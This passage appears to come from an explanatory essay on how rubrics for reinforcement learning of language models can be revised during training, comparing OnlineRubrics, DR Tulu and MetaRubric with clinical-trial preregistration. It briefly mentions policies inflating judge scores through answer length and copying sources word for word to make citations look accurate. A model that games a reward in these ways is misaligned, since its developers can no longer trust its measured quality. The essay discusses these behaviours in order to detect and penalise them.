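2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, and gives each a weight.
3. The system removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
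4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the policy's answers on the original human-written criteria plus the new ones, and the policy updates.

The original criteria never change. New criteria are used to score the same answers that prompted them, then discarded before the next step.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three rows below come from training on general questions, and the last two from training on science and mathematics. AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with a baseline's.

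| Test | Human-written rubric only | New criteria, compared with previous step | New criteria, compared with original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 30.4 | 31.5 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 52.4 | 56.5 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.2 | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 79.9 | 80.5 | 80.0 |

The gain of almost nine points on AlpacaEval shrinks to two or three after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. Rezaei and colleagues also tried adding one fixed set of general requirements to every human-written rubric. This version, whose criteria existed before training, scored 30.3 on the length-adjusted measure, almost the same as the 30.4 in the table, but it did less well on the other tests, including 53.8 on Arena-Hard. The gains were at most two points on GPQA and GSM8K,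 whose scores are the hardest of these to inflate because the questions have known answers.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If the true measure of quality contains criteria that the rubric lacks, the error in the direction of each policy update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers that limit. But the argument assumes that every criterion in the rubric is part of the true measure. If o3-mini writes a criterion unrelated to quality, the proof no longer applies, and the update may get worse.

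Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long, cited reports. Their method also removes criteria:

1. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and a language model writes initial criteria from what it finds. These stay in use throughout. (For some questions, the initial criteria came from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset instead.)
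2. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all of the policy's answers to a question, along with its searches. It adds criteria that reward useful new information and criteria that penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers on each criterion.
4. The system drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. It ranks the rest by how widely the scores vary and keeps only those at the top.

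Evolving criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points more than the initial criteria alone, and the gap widened as training went on. The benchmarks used their own fixed rubrics, which people had written or checked. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the policy's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the improvement did not depend on evolving criteria.

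Writing better rubrics in advance also helped, even without later revisions. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, those based on web searches produced an average of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics that a model wrote from memory.

The rule for dropping criteria can remove important ones. If every answer about a child's fever omits the aspirin warning, an added criterion requiring it gives them all the same score, so the system removes it. Removing it doesn't affect learning at that step, because the algorithm learns only from differences between answers. But the criterion will be missing later, when an answer does include the warning. Ranking by variation also favours criteria on which answers differ a lot, whether or not those criteria matter. Essential requirements therefore belong in the permanent set.

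### Revising only between stages

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) allows much smaller changes. It is meant to stop judges from giving credit for things an answer doesn't contain. In one test, Fan and Yoon deleted whatever a criterion required from 1,000 answers that had received credit for it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82% of them, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 70%. Fan and Yoon blame loose wording as well as careless judging. If a criterion says "considers the patient's location", a judge may give credit to an answer that only mentions regional differences, while "asks for the patient's location" is harder to misread.

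MetaRubric keeps the rubric fixed during each stage of training. Between stages, it makes two kinds of change:

1. A model marks up to 96 recent answers. The system then raises the weight of the kinds of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, and lowers the others.
2. A model proposes clearer wording for one criterion. The system tests the new wording on answers to 20 held-out cases. It accepts the wording if agreement with a reference panel rises by more than 0.02 and a separate review finds that the meaning hasn't changed.

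The weights can change only slowly. If the policy fails one group of criteria 60% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%, that group's weight rises by about 2%. No weight may rise more than 20% above its starting value, and a minor criterion may never outweigh a serious one.

The acceptance test is less strict than it looks. If each of the 20 cases supplies one verdict, one more agreement raises the total by 0.05, which is enough to pass. A rewording that flips two verdicts at random would pass a quarter of the time. By the end of training, the system had revised 45% of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria at least once. The limit of one proposal therefore presumably applies to each prompt's rubric separately.

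The table shows results for two small models from the Qwen3-4B family, one for medical conversations and one for questions about dental X-rays.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard accuracy | Dental X-ray questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Standard algorithm, original rubric | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm | 13.3 | 25.7 |
| MetaRubric without any revisions | 9.9 | 22.0 |
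| Full MetaRubric | 13.0 | 26.4 |
| MetaRubric's final rubric, used from the start | 9.0 | 21.8 |

Revising the rubric added 3.2 points on one test and 4.4 on the other. But MetaRubric without revisions did slightly worse than standard training, and changing the algorithm helped about as much as the full MetaRubric. Fan and Yoon ran each version only once, so any of these differences may be partly due to chance.

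Most surprisingly, the last row shows that training on the final rubric from the start barely improved on no training. It should have worked well if the revisions had simply produced a better description of a good answer. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of revisions matters, because each one addresses the errors the policy is making at the time. If they are right, a developer can't get the same benefit by revising the rubric in a trial run and then fixing it for the real one. That would be a serious argument against fixing criteria completely, but one run per version is too little evidence for it.

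On PubMedQA, which has known answers, the full MetaRubric method scored 78.4 and standard training scored 72.4 with the same small model. Fan and Yoon did not test MetaRubric without revisions on PubMedQA, so the gain may come from other parts of the method, such as its checks that the evidence appears in the answer.

### How these methods compare with preregistration

| | OnlineRubrics | DR Tulu | MetaRubric |
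|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a change | Every step | Every step | End of a stage |
| Who makes it | o3-mini | GPT-4.1, with a rule for dropping criteria | GPT-5.4-mini, with a formula for weights |
| What stays fixed | Original criteria | Initial criteria | Meaning of the original criteria and their order of importance |
| Is the revision rule set beforehand? | The procedure, but with no test of new criteria | The procedure and the rule for dropping | Yes, with numerical limits |
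| Are older answers scored again? | No | No | Only a held-out set, to test new wording |
| Does something untouched by the revisions judge success? | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the end of training |

The criteria that OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu add are not fixed in advance, because a model writes them after reading the answers they will score. But the methods aren't equivalent to p-hacking, since the model gains nothing if a particular answer wins, and the OnlineRubrics prompt labels the two answers only A and B. The procedure is also automatic, so the developer can't intervene after a disappointing score.

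Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can still create feedback loops, let the criteria drift and make the result depend too heavily on the evaluator. MetaRubric also shares RubricArmor's weakness, because one model judges the answers, proposes new wording, reviews it and serves as the reference panel.

Comparing answers with one another also misses faults that they share. If every current answer recommends antibiotics, no pair will differ on that point. OnlineRubrics can catch such a fault by comparing the policy's answers with those of the original model, which may not have it. A comparison with the previous step would miss a fault that had already spread by then.

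Without rescoring, the training curve is also hard to interpret. If the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while the criteria change, the answers may have improved or the criteria may have become easier. All three teams could still measure progress because they tested the finished policies on benchmarks that the revisions did not change.

### An illustrative revision rule for the fever rubric

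The following rule is an invented example that nobody has tested. It combines the planned looks of a clinical trial with the limits in MetaRubric, but people decide on the change. The developer locks the rule and the first version of the rubric before training.

- **Trigger.** Every 100 steps, physicians read 100 of the policy's answers about feverish children. They review the rubric if at least five answers share a harmful fault that the rubric doesn't penalise. One answer is enough if the advice could kill a child. The training score can't trigger a review.
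- **Reviewers.** Two physicians from outside the training team write the change. They don't know the scores or which training method produced the answers. They may add a criterion or clarify one, but may not delete one or lower its weight.
- **Test.** The new version must catch the fault in stored examples and leave the scores of 50 sound answers unchanged.
- **Version record.** Each version gets a number, a date, a digital fingerprint and a stated reason, and the old version stays on file. PsychArchives, a repository for psychology, handles changed plans similarly, according to *Update your preregistration*, by giving the new version its own time stamp and identifier.
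- **Rescoring.** The judge scores stored answers from before and after the change under both versions.

The threshold of five keeps rare faults from triggering constant revisions. If 10% of the policy's answers contain a particular fault, a sample of 100 will include at least five of them about 98% of the time. If only 1% do, that will happen about 0.3% of the time, and the chance of it happening at least once in ten checks is about 3%.

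Suppose 12 of the 100 answers at step 300 claim that antibiotics cure every fever. The physicians add a rule that any answer making this claim scores zero. Training continues with version 2, and the judge scores the stored answers under both versions.

| Answers from | Answers with the false claim | Average score, version 1 | Average score, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 2% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
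| Step 300 | 12% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Step 400 | 1% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The drop from 0.70 to 0.62 at step 300 comes entirely from the new rule, because both versions scored the same answers. Between steps 300 and 400, the policy's score rose by 0.06 under version 2 and fell by only 0.01 under version 1, so the policy stopped making the false claim without getting much worse at anything else the rubric measures. A report that gave only the score in use at each step would show a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 and suggest that the revision had failed.

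If the developer is comparing two training methods, both runs must switch to version 2 at the same step, even if only one of them produced the fault. Otherwise the run with the stricter rubric would be learning a different task. The final held-out test stays the same whatever the physicians change, and neither they nor the training team sees its results until training ends.
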